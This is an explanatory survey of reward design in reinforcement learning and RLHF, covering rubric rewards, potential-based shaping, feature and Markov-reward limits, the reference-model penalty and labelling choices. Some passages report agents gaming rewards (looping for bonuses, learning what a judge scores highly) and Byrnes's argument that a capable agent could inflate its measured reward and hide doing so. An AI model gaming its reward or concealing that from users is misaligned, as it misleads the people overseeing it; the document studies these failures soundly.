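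In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use this calculation to argue for graded rewards. They trained a small language model to rewrite search queries, with a reward that combines a rubric score and an automatic score for the documents the query retrieves. Rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward, and retrieval improved by up to 6% on one measure. Robot designers add a progress bonus to a delivery reward for much the same reason.

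Rubrics can also assess what a check leaves out. Another survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), points out that a reward for the correct final answer doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. It cites work that penalises unsound steps in maths solutions even when the final answer is correct. It also cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards for problems with known answers and rubrics for open-ended questions outperformed using either alone.

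*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a system whose reward comes almost entirely from rubrics. The Qwen team trained a language model to predict how a computer environment, such as a terminal or a phone app, will respond to an action. A judge model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the reward is five times the average score, so it ranges from 5 to 25. For some of the data, a program also awards 0 or 25.

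The developers combine the rubric and the rule at a ratio of 9 to 1. If these are weights on the two scores, a prediction that the judge scores 4 on average gets $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 25 = 20.5$ when it passes the program's check and 18 when it fails. Although the rule has a small weight, the developers credit it with helping to prevent the model from raising its reward just by learning what the judge scores highly.

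They also tried two other ways of using a judge model. In one, the judge compared the prediction with an earlier version's output and picked the one closer to the real response, but training was slow. In the other, the judge decided whether the prediction could have come from a real environment, and the model barely learned. All three methods count as AI feedback, so readers can learn little from that label about what the developers rewarded.

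### Who writes the criteria

HealthBench is a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 of these conversations, using several different rewards, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | Score on the physicians' rubrics |
| --- | --- |
| A judge's overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
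| The same, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a language model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a language model with reference answers | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' own, even on a test that used physicians' rubrics, but only when the model had a reference answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues treat these answers as a stand-in for expert supervision. They also call even the weakest rubric method significantly better than scoring against a reference answer, which somewhat overstates a gap of 0.3 points.

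A rubric that physicians write before training is a specification, because they write it in response to a patient's question without seeing what the model in training will say. It differs from a traditional reward function mainly in that it is written in ordinary language and covers a single conversation.

Bansal and colleagues' rubric is both feedback and specification. Financial experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, which is feedback on behaviour. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the names and dates in the question. Before training, they checked the rubric's scores against expert grades they had set aside. During training the rubric stayed fixed, and no expert saw the model's outputs.

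A rubric written by a language model may involve no human judgement of answers. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' *QUBRIC* (2026), stronger "teacher" models and the model in training answer the same question, and another model turns the differences between their answers into criteria, which then stay fixed. The rubric has the form of a specification, but its content comes from how other language models tend to answer. People chose the teachers and wrote the prompts, but otherwise contributed little to the standard for any particular answer.

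Zhang and colleagues distinguish criteria that contain the knowledge needed to grade an answer from criteria that rely on the judge for it, a distinction that is useful for all three kinds of rubric. A criterion of the first type might require an answer to state that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding, so the judge only has to find that statement in the answer. A criterion of the second type might require a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands, and grading it requires knowledge of the science. A rubric made up of the first type is close to a hand-specified objective, while one made up of the second type is closer to asking for the judge's opinion.

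On a test of difficult prompts, *QUBRIC* raised a model's score from 71.0 to 76.5. Much of this gain depended on rewriting the questions to have more definite answers. With the original questions, training on rubrics lowered the score to 68.6. Training on constraints that a program could check gave an even lower score, 63.8, although it was the best method on a test of following exact instructions. So what computed the reward affected what the model became good at.

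Rubrics can also come from people's comparisons. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on generating and editing images, a model receives a pair of images and a person's choice between them, and writes criteria to explain the choice. The system then checks whether a judge using those criteria would choose the same image. It revises criteria that fail and discards those that keep failing. A language model merges the rest into one rubric, which a judge model uses to compare new images.

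This raised the judges' agreement with human choices by 1.7 to 6.3 points. On one benchmark, GPT-5 improved from 72.4% to 76.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76.6% to 78.3%. A conventional reward model trained on human comparisons reached 76.9% on the same benchmark, so the written rubric gave similar accuracy in a form that people can read and edit.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the rubric writer. One model writes a rubric, and a second model, the judge, uses it to pick the better of two answers. The rubric writer earns 1 if the pick matches the recorded preference and 0 if it doesn't, and the judge's reward is based on the same check. This training reward has the form of RLVR, with the recorded preferences as the correct answers. The method scored 4.7% higher on average than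 earlier ones on tests of reward models.

Such rubrics are specifications derived from feedback. They resemble Shi and Knox's reward formula, whose weights come from a person's answers, except that the comparisons also supply the criteria. The checks in both papers show only that a rubric reproduces a choice. A person might have picked an image for its colours while the rubric credits its composition, and the difference would not show until an image had good colours and poor composition. The recorded preferences may also not come from people. UltraFeedback, one of the datasets Xu and colleagues use to prepare their models, contains ratings from GPT-4.

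### What the 2026 survey includes

Shan and Shao use a two-tier rule to select papers for their survey. A method is core if explicit, structured criteria in natural language directly affect the training or evaluation signal. General methods, including RLVR and direct preference optimisation, are supporting material unless they use such criteria. Constitutional AI is central to the survey under this rule, and they treat Constitutional AI's principles as a general rubric that applies to every prompt. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rule is outside the core because it is a program rather than a set of criteria in natural language.

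Kaufmann and colleagues' rule for RLHF depends on where the goal comes from, whereas this survey's rule depends on the form in which the goal is written. A checklist qualifies whether a physician or a language model wrote it. That rule suits the survey, which discusses at length vague wording and how its meaning can shift during training, but it can't separate human feedback from specification.

The rule is also looser in practice. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, are supposed to be supporting material unless a rubric guides them. But the survey's main table includes a well-known one whose only criterion is whether each step is correct, on the grounds that this is an implicit rubric. If an unwritten standard of correctness counts as a rubric, an accuracy rule seems to count as one too.

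### Rewards from the world

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (David Silver and Richard Sutton, 2025) makes a different distinction, between human prejudgement and rewards grounded in the world. Prejudgement means that a person rates an action without seeing its consequences, as when an expert reads a cake recipe and judges whether it is good. A grounded reward measures a consequence, such as whether the people who ate the cake liked it.

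Silver and Sutton mainly argue that if experts must approve of a strategy before it earns reward, an agent can't learn strategies that are better than the experts realise, whereas rewarding a measured outcome avoids this limit. They also expect grounded signals to be plentiful once agents act in the world for long periods. Their many examples include exam results, energy consumption, profit and health measurements.

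This distinction is separate from the four labels. Someone who compares two on-screen answers about descaling is prejudging them, and so is a physician who writes a rubric. Someone who reports that the machine works again is giving grounded human feedback. The judges in Christiano and colleagues' study watched what a simulated robot had done, so their feedback was more grounded than most of the comparisons used to train chatbots.

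Human feedback still sets the goal in the proposal. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a reward function, possibly a neural network, would then combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's reports of satisfaction would adjust which signals the function uses and how it combines them. This feedback works at the upper level, and the agent does most of its learning at the lower level, from the measurements. The proposal needs much less human input than ordinary RLHF. In the terms of this reference, the measurements are engineered features, and the weights on them come from feedback.

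*Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal website, agrees that agents need signals based on what actually happened, but objects that an account centred on reward leaves out how much people learn from each other through language.

The researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more serious objection in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Silver and Sutton rely on users to notice when the reward is wrong and correct it. Byrnes argues that this stops working with a sufficiently capable agent, which could raise the measurements or the user's reported satisfaction by means the user would hate, and hide that it was doing so. In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes expects ordinary correction to keep working for language models like OpenAI's o3, since developers can penalise flagrant lying as easily as they can reward a correct maths answer. The objection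 concerns future systems in which reinforcement learning has a much larger role, the kind Silver and Sutton have in mind.

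## Does added guidance change the goal or only the speed of learning?

Designers add partial credit and progress bonuses to help an agent learn. Kaufmann and colleagues exclude this help from RLHF because it supplements a goal the agent already has. Excluding it is reasonable only if it does not change that goal.

Following earlier work, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between using reward to define the task and using it as "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task. A designer may add a bonus only to help the agent learn, but change the task by accident. One way to check is to compare the best policy with and without the bonus. If it is the same, the bonus has not changed the goal.

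### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus passes this test if it has the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before a move, $s'$ the state after it, and $\gamma$ the task's discount factor. The function $\Phi$, called the potential, gives each state a number, usually higher for states that look closer to success. The agent earns a bonus when it moves to a better state and loses that bonus if it moves back.

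The proof rests on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. The first move contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second contributes $\gamma$ times $\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)$, and its second term removes the first term of the move before. Over $T$ moves, only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

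If the attempt goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the attempt ends, designers set the final state's potential to zero. Either way, the agent's total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where it started. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) points out that this holds for every policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

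An example task has two places, A and B, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent starts at A and can move between the two. From B it can also move to a goal worth 4, which ends the attempt. Going straight to the goal earns $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$.

A designer might try to speed up learning by adding a plain bonus of 1 for each move from A to B. The agent can then collect the bonus on every second move indefinitely, which earns $1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots = 5.26$. Finishing earns only $1 + 3.6 = 4.6$, so the best policy is now to never finish.

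With a potential of 1 at B and 0 elsewhere, the move from A to B adds 0.9 to the reward and the move back subtracts 1. The discounted total for one round trip is $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. The move from B to the goal also subtracts 1, so going from A through B to the goal earns $0.9 + 0.9 \times (4 - 1) = 3.6$.

| | Loop forever | Go to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 3.6 |
| Bonus of 1 for each move from A to B | 5.26 | 4.6 |
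| Potential of 1 at B | 0 | 3.6 |

Randløv and Alstrøm observed this loop in 1998 when they trained a simulated cyclist with a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. Klassen quotes their report that the agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

The potential must be zero wherever an attempt ends, or the added guidance can change which behavior is best. Suppose the agent can also end the attempt by falling down a stairwell next to B, for no reward, and somebody has given the stairwell a potential of 5 by mistake. The leftover term is then $0.9^2 \times 5 = 4.05$, and falling down the stairs beats reaching the goal. According to Bahrpeyma, the original theorem lacked this condition, which a later paper introduced, and a potential that the agent learns won't satisfy it unless the designer imposes it.

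Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential form is necessary in a limited sense. For any bonus without it, there is an environment where the bonus changes the best policy. A plain bonus of 0.5 does no harm in the example, because looping earns 2.63 and finishing earns 4.1. But if the goal were worth 2 instead of 4, finishing would earn only 2.3 and the agent would loop. A designer who knows the environment well can safely use other bonuses, and Bahrpeyma reviews several newer constructions that are safe under extra assumptions. One of them rewards the agent for exploring and then subtracts the whole amount before the attempt ends.

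The theorem doesn't specify which potential to use. Klassen notes that the ideal one is the value of each state under the best policy, here 3.6 for A and 4 for B. The best move then earns exactly 0 in every state, while going back from B to A immediately earns −0.76, so the agent can find the best policy by looking one move ahead. But anyone who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice designers use rough guesses, such as the distance to the goal.

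### Why praise rarely has this form

A trainer watching a robot praises its actions and does not work out a potential, which assigns a value to each place. The trainer who gave the coffee robot 1 for every step towards the desk and −0.5 for every step away taught it to pace up and down. For the same praise to fit the potential form over a 20-step route, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty for stepping back would have to rise from 0.64 next to the kitchen to 0.97 next to the desk. These figures come from a potential equal to minus the praise still to come, which is −18.2 at the start and −1 one step from the desk.

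Even a trainer whose rewards matched differences in a potential function would have to keep the same potentials throughout training. "Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback", which introduced COACH, reports that people tend to judge an action against what the agent usually does. The same step can therefore earn praise early in training and no response later, whereas a fixed potential gives it the same reward every time.

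Writing the advice down in advance doesn't solve the problem either. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states. She gives the action a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second, the bonus is the difference between the two potentials, which is zero without discounting, so her advice is lost.

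### Converting advice into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to let the agent do the conversion. The expert supplies any bonus she likes, $R^\dagger$. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second value function $\Phi(s,a)$ from the negative of her bonus, and uses the running estimates as potentials. Once the second function has settled, it satisfies

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s',a')\right]$$

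Rearranging gives $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')] - \Phi(s,a) = R^\dagger(s,a)$, so on average the agent receives exactly the bonus the expert asked for, as a difference between potentials.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus for every move right or down. An agent that received the bonus directly got worse over 100 attempts, as it learned to go round in circles. The agent with the converted bonus learned much faster than one with no advice.

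In the second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the plain bonus did far less damage because the goal is to keep going. The bonus still changed the goal, though, because it rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. An agent that held the pole perfectly upright would have earned none of it.

The conversion may not preserve the original goal. If the extra reward averages out to $R^\dagger$, a fully trained agent maximises $R + R^\dagger$, just as it would if $R^\dagger$ were added directly as a bonus. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake in the proof. An ordinary potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Here the potential also depends on the action, so the ranking may change.

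At B, for instance, finishing is worth 4, and going back to A before finishing is worth $0.9 \times 3.6 = 3.24$. Suppose the potential is 0 for finishing and −1 for going back. The shaped values are then 4 and 4.24, so an agent that picks the higher one goes back. To make the right choice, it has to add the potential to each shaped value before comparing them. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the same rule for fixed potentials that depend on the action. Harutyunyan and colleagues knew a correction was necessary, but they based it on the potential's initial value, which they set to zero, and concluded that the agent could skip it. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the correction has to use the potential's current value, which soon changes from zero.

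The original tests used only good advice, so the error did not show. Behboudian and colleagues put an agent on a two-by-two grid with an "expert" who rewarded every move away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best route with the 2015 method, even with much more exploration, but it did with the corrected method. When the expert gave good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice at all. The potential keeps changing during training, so what the agent adds back does not exactly match what the shaping took away, and with good advice the difference counts against the recommended moves.

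Their repair leaves the reward alone. The agent learns the value of each action from the original reward and keeps the advice in a separate function. When it chooses, it maximises

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

where $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each attempt until it reaches 0. This is close to the action biasing that Knox and Stone tried with button presses. The agent found the best route despite the bad expert, and good advice sped up learning on the larger grid and on the pole. The comparison was a little generous, because Behboudian and colleagues picked the rate at which $\xi$ fell separately for each expert. On the small grid, the advice faded over 5 attempts when it was bad and over 50 when it was good. Somebody who already knows how good the advice is has less need of a guarantee.

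Fading out a potential-based bonus takes similar care. The theorem extends to potentials that change during training, but only if the potential added when the agent enters a state matches the one subtracted when it leaves. Suppose a designer halves the bonus just after the agent has moved from A to B. The agent gained 0.9 on the way there and loses only 0.5 on the way back, so the round trip leaves a net gain of 0.45 after discounting. Bahrpeyma gives the correct version, which applies the new weight to the state the agent arrives in. The first move then gains 0.45 and the second loses 0.5, so the net gain after discounting is zero. None of the schedule-based methods in Bahrpeyma's review uses this version.

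### The same best policy, different behaviour

Even if a designer gets all of this right, the added guidance can still change how the trained robot behaves, because the theorem is about the best policy and training usually stops before the agent finds it. If an engineer had stopped training the Frogger agents after 2,000 games, the agent given people's written advice would have been able to cross the road, while the agent without it would mostly have failed.

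Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent that receives the shaping bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential as its first guess at the value of each state. For most common ways of choosing actions, the two agents' behavior is indistinguishable. This is good reason to treat potential-based shaping as mere help, since experience can correct a first guess. But a bad first guess sends the agent to the wrong places early on, and it may take a long time to discover the mistake.

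The equivalence holds for agents that store a separate value for every state and action. With neural networks, details that are irrelevant in the theorem affect learning. Müller and Kudenko's *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the rewards from the environment. Adding a constant to every potential improved learning, as Bahrpeyma reports, although in theory it shifts every total equally. In the example with A and B, adding 10 to both potentials takes 1 point off every move between them. If the agent's estimates start at zero, actions it has tried will look worse than actions it hasn't, which probably makes it explore more.

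Guidance can also decide between policies that the reward rates equally. The whole set of best policies stays the same under the theorem, and there may be several. If the route along the wall and the route across the carpet are equally short, a reward for fast delivery rates them the same, and a person's advice to keep to the wall may decide which one the robot learns. By the formal test, the advice hasn't changed the goal, even though keeping off the carpet was the part of the goal that mattered to the carpet's owner.

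So the test doesn't sort methods into goal and help as cleanly as that distinction suggests. A bonus that fails the test can change the goal, and Kaufmann and colleagues' reason for excluding shaping does not cover it. Even when a bonus passes and leaves the stated goal intact, it can affect what people get from a finite amount of training.

### What the features leave out

Engineered features need a different version of the test, because they add no reward of their own. They limit which rewards anybody can express.

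Suppose the coffee robot's reward can use two measurements, whether a cup reached the desk and how many steps the trip took. The person waiting for the coffee values a delivery at 10, minus 0.1 for each step and 1 for each tenth of the coffee spilled. A quick trip takes 20 steps and spills half the coffee, so it is worth $10 - 2 - 5 = 3$ to them. A steady trip takes 30 steps and spills nothing, so it is worth 7.

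The designer has to write

$$r = w_1 \cdot \text{delivered} + w_2 \cdot \text{steps}$$

No pair of weights gives the person what they want. Both trips deliver a cup, so the steady one can score higher only if $w_2$ is positive, which rewards the robot for every extra step. A 200-step trip that spills half the coffee would then score higher than both. If $w_2$ is negative, the robot takes the quick trip and spills.

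Human feedback doesn't solve this problem if the reward model's only inputs are the same two measurements. People who watch the trips will notice the spill and prefer the steady trip, but the model will fit their choices by rewarding slowness. A neural network in place of the weighted sum could learn to give 30-step trips the highest reward. But a 30-step trip with a full cup and one with half a cup produce identical measurements, so any function of those measurements gives them the same reward, however many comparisons people supply.

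A tilt sensor would help, since coffee spills when the cup tips, and a camera pointed at the cup would help more. Adding these sensors widens the range of goals the robot can have. Using their readings in the reward therefore differs from giving them to the policy as extra input. If only the reward uses the tilt reading, the robot can still learn to avoid spills, though perhaps by driving slowly everywhere. If only the policy receives it, the robot could keep the cup level, but the reward gives it no reason to.

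When Kaufmann and colleagues exclude feature engineering along with shaping, they treat both as additions to an existing objective. That description fits features that only the policy uses, but features that are inputs to the reward are chosen before the objective is defined and determine what it can depend on.

### Goals that no reward can express

Measuring everything would still not be enough for some goals. Abel and colleagues studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They describe a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some reward makes exactly those policies best.

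Their simplest example of a failure is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Suppose the coffee robot passes through two corridors, and people want it to keep to the same side in both but don't care which side. If left-left and right-right are both to be best, then left and right must both be best choices in each corridor. But then left-right, which people wanted to rule out, is just as good.

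The usual fix is to add the missing history to the state. If the state records which side the robot took in the first corridor, a reward can penalise switching sides. Someone has to foresee that this record is needed, much as someone has to think of the tilt sensor.

Abel and colleagues found these failures in nearly every setting they tested. For each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a reward could express each set. The proportion that could be expressed varied widely between settings and fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but someone must first list the acceptable policies. Even when a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works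 in both.

A reward model fitted to people's comparisons has the same limit if it scores each step from the current state alone. Someone comparing two long clips can see that the robot switched sides halfway and object to it, but a sum of separate step scores can't represent that objection. The model therefore loses some of what people express, however good their feedback is.

### The penalty for straying from a reference model

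In RLHF for language models, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, called the reference model, also looks like a technical aid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this penalty, weighted by $\beta$, is meant to stop the model from exploiting the reward model's errors. In many implementations, the score is given once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty is applied at each word.

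Unlike a potential-based bonus, the penalty doesn't cancel. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under the combined objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it back through control theory to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

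Suppose the reference model gives a poor answer with probability 0.8 and a better one with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. Without a penalty, the best policy gives the better answer every time. With $\beta = 1$, the answers' weights are $0.8$ and $0.2 \times e = 0.54$, so the policy gives the better answer with probability $0.54/1.34$, or 40%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the better answer's weight is $0.2 \times e^4 = 10.9$, and the probability rises to 93%.

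At $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the better answer 40% of the time, so more training would not raise that share. Its reward minus its penalty is 0.30. A model that always gave the better answer would score −0.61, since it would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of $\ln 5$, about 1.61. A model that never moved from the reference would score 0.2.

The reference model can outweigh the reward even when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.25$, the best policy would give a third answer with a reward of 2 and a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference model only about 2.5% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reducing $\beta$ towards zero concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring answers among those with nonzero probability under the reference model.

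The penalty changes the objective, even though developers add it as a safeguard and one could argue that the real goal is still whatever the reward model scores highly. Where the reward model is wrong, the policy with 40% may well serve users better than the one with 100%, but progress on one objective needn't carry over to the other. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) points out that a learning algorithm that loses very little on the penalised objective may still do poorly on the plain reward.

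The model's goal comes from two sources. The reference model, which was often trained in part on answers that people wrote, indicates what a normal answer looks like, and the reward model indicates which answers people prefer. How much each one counts depends on $\beta$, which is a setting rather than a demonstration or a comparison. A developer usually picks it by trying a few values and looking at the results.

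## How much of the goal do designers still write?

Designers who use RLHF do not have to write a reward function, but they still write some of the goal. They choose the weight $\beta$ on the reference-model penalty, and they make other choices that determine what people can express and how much each judgement counts.

Suppose a company pays people to compare a chatbot's answers to questions such as how to descale a coffee machine. Its developers have to make at least seven choices that can change which answer earns the most reward:

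| Choice | Possible effect on the descaling answer |
| --- | --- |
| Who labels | Someone who has repaired these machines notices a wrong ratio of descaler to water |
| What the instructions contain | "Prefer short answers" favours one that omits rinsing the tank |
| Which outputs people compare | If no answer mentions rinsing, nobody can reward it |
| Which question people answer | "Which is safer?" and "Which is more helpful?" have different winners |
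| How to merge disagreement | A majority vote of three to two discards two people's reasons |
| Which choice model to fit | "Much better" may or may not count for more than "slightly better" |
| How to weight several rewards | A friendly tone may make up for a safety fault |

### Labellers and their instructions

The best-documented case is InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The researchers also graded answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. A candidate who ranked answers carefully but differently from the researchers was therefore less likely to be hired.

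The screening may have mattered less than one would expect, because it made little difference which contractors from this pool did the work. The researchers hired a second group from the same vendors without the test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, about as often as the first group did. They also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the labellers. These models predicted the remaining labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training data.

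The researchers told the labellers who produced the reward model's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". Training a model to refuse requests would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

The resulting model usually followed users' instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When asked to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This is consistent with putting helpfulness first, but the researchers did not train a second model under the other priorities for comparison.

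The model also often hedged when a plain answer was available, and the researchers suspect this was because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors, though the researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode.

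OpenAI gave labellers something close to a decision rule for the final evaluations. They were usually to favour the more truthful and harmless answer. They were to choose the more helpful one only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not high-stakes, such as giving medical advice. But labellers had to decide what "much" and "slightly" meant. In borderline cases, they were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

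*Lecture 8*, Lambert's 2026 lecture on preference data, describes the InstructGPT instructions as the specification that actually shapes the labels. Developers don't always specify this much. In an early project, Anthropic's researchers largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues on whether RLHF labels reflect real preferences, points out that one labeller may then take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, so each can be consistent and still answer a different question.

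### What people see and what they are asked

Labellers can only choose among the outputs that developers give them. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Most of the answers came from models that OpenAI had already trained on demonstrations, and most of the prompts came from its customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees and their contacts.

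In robotics, the system often selects what to show people as it learns. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, trained reward models on ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". From each attempt they selected, their system was equally likely to take a random segment or the one with the highest predicted reward. This directs attention to promising behaviour, but the current reward model's predictions also affect which of its mistakes people will see.

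How much of the goal designers write also depends on what they ask people to judge. The developers of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, asked two different questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". They based the rules on published research about harmful language and consulted an in-house lawyer about some of them. In one task, a person saw a single rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had. In the other, people chose the best of several replies.

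The developers trained a separate reward model on each kind of answer. When they used only the preferences, the chatbot gave replies that people liked much more than the original model's, but it broke more rules. Adding the rule judgements to the reward or hostile conversations to the training data lowered the violation rate, and doing both lowered it most. When people tried to make the final system break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of the conversations.

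Glaese and colleagues note that many of the people who chose between replies had never done the rule task, so they may have unknowingly picked replies that broke rules. Their choices were honest human feedback, but the question these people answered did not involve the developers' rules.

Even the answer scale affects the data. Lambert compares a five-point scale with a tie in the middle to an eight-point scale without one, which Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude. On the eight-point scale, a person who sees no difference still has to pick a side. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, reports that when people can declare a tie, developers often discard it.

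### How much discretion labellers have

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much room annotators have to decide for themselves. They took two public sets of human comparisons, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and a Chinese safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of answers, they asked the language model GPT-4o which answer better fitted each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" or "reject cruelty". There were three possible results:

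- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of answer pairs, where somebody has to decide which principle matters more. When no principle favored either answer, the principles gave no guidance. Even when the principles favored the same answer, people chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in the PKU data.

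The figures are evidence that a plausible list of principles, written after the labellers chose, does not reproduce their choices. Buyl and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The labellers had never seen the 21 principles and may have had good reasons that weren't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some answers, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge.

In the PKU data, the question annotators answered also affected how their labels ranked the principles. Annotators marked which answer was better overall, which was more helpful and which was safer. Buyl and colleagues derived a ranking from each set of labels, using the pairs of answers where principles conflicted. The overall ranking ordered 26% of pairs of principles differently from the helpfulness ranking, and 32% differently from the safety ranking. A developer who trains on the safety labels therefore chooses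 different priorities from one who trains on the overall labels, even though the answers are the same.

### Turning labels into one reward

When people disagree, developers have to decide whose labels count. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but to save money OpenAI mostly had only one person label each comparison. Any disagreement over those comparisons went unrecorded, and the reward model learned from whichever person got the task.

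Developers may also remove labellers who seem unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. People whose ratings were less consistent were also more lenient, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A step that an engineer might regard as routine data cleaning would therefore make the standard of harm stricter here. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train models on the filtered labels, so they don't show whether the result would be better.

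The statistical model that links labels to rewards adds its own assumptions. Kharyal and colleagues compare their method for learning from ratings with an earlier one, which divides the range of possible returns into bands and pulls each clip's predicted return towards the middle of its band. With three equal bands between 0 and 1, the predicted returns of all clips rated "good" are pulled towards 0.83, even if some clips are much better than others. The newer method requires only that "good" clips score above "neutral" ones and "neutral" above "bad". A reward function that perfectly matches the person's ratings is always among the newer method's best-fitting solutions, but the earlier method can rule it out.

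That result assumes that the person has a fixed reward function and rates without error, an assumption Ghafouri and colleagues question. In another dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

If there is more than one reward, designers also decide how to combine them. Sparrow's training reward added the preference score to the average of the rule scores, after rescaling both. It also included scores from programs that checked whether a reply was valid and concise. The developers specified conciseness directly, so nobody had to judge it.

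Averaging gives each rule the same weight, so a threat counts as much as a piece of financial advice. It also makes a single violation cheap. Suppose the rule model gives a reply 1 on 22 rules and 0.001 on the other, meaning that it almost certainly breaks that rule. The average is

$$\frac{22 + 0.001}{23} \approx 0.957$$

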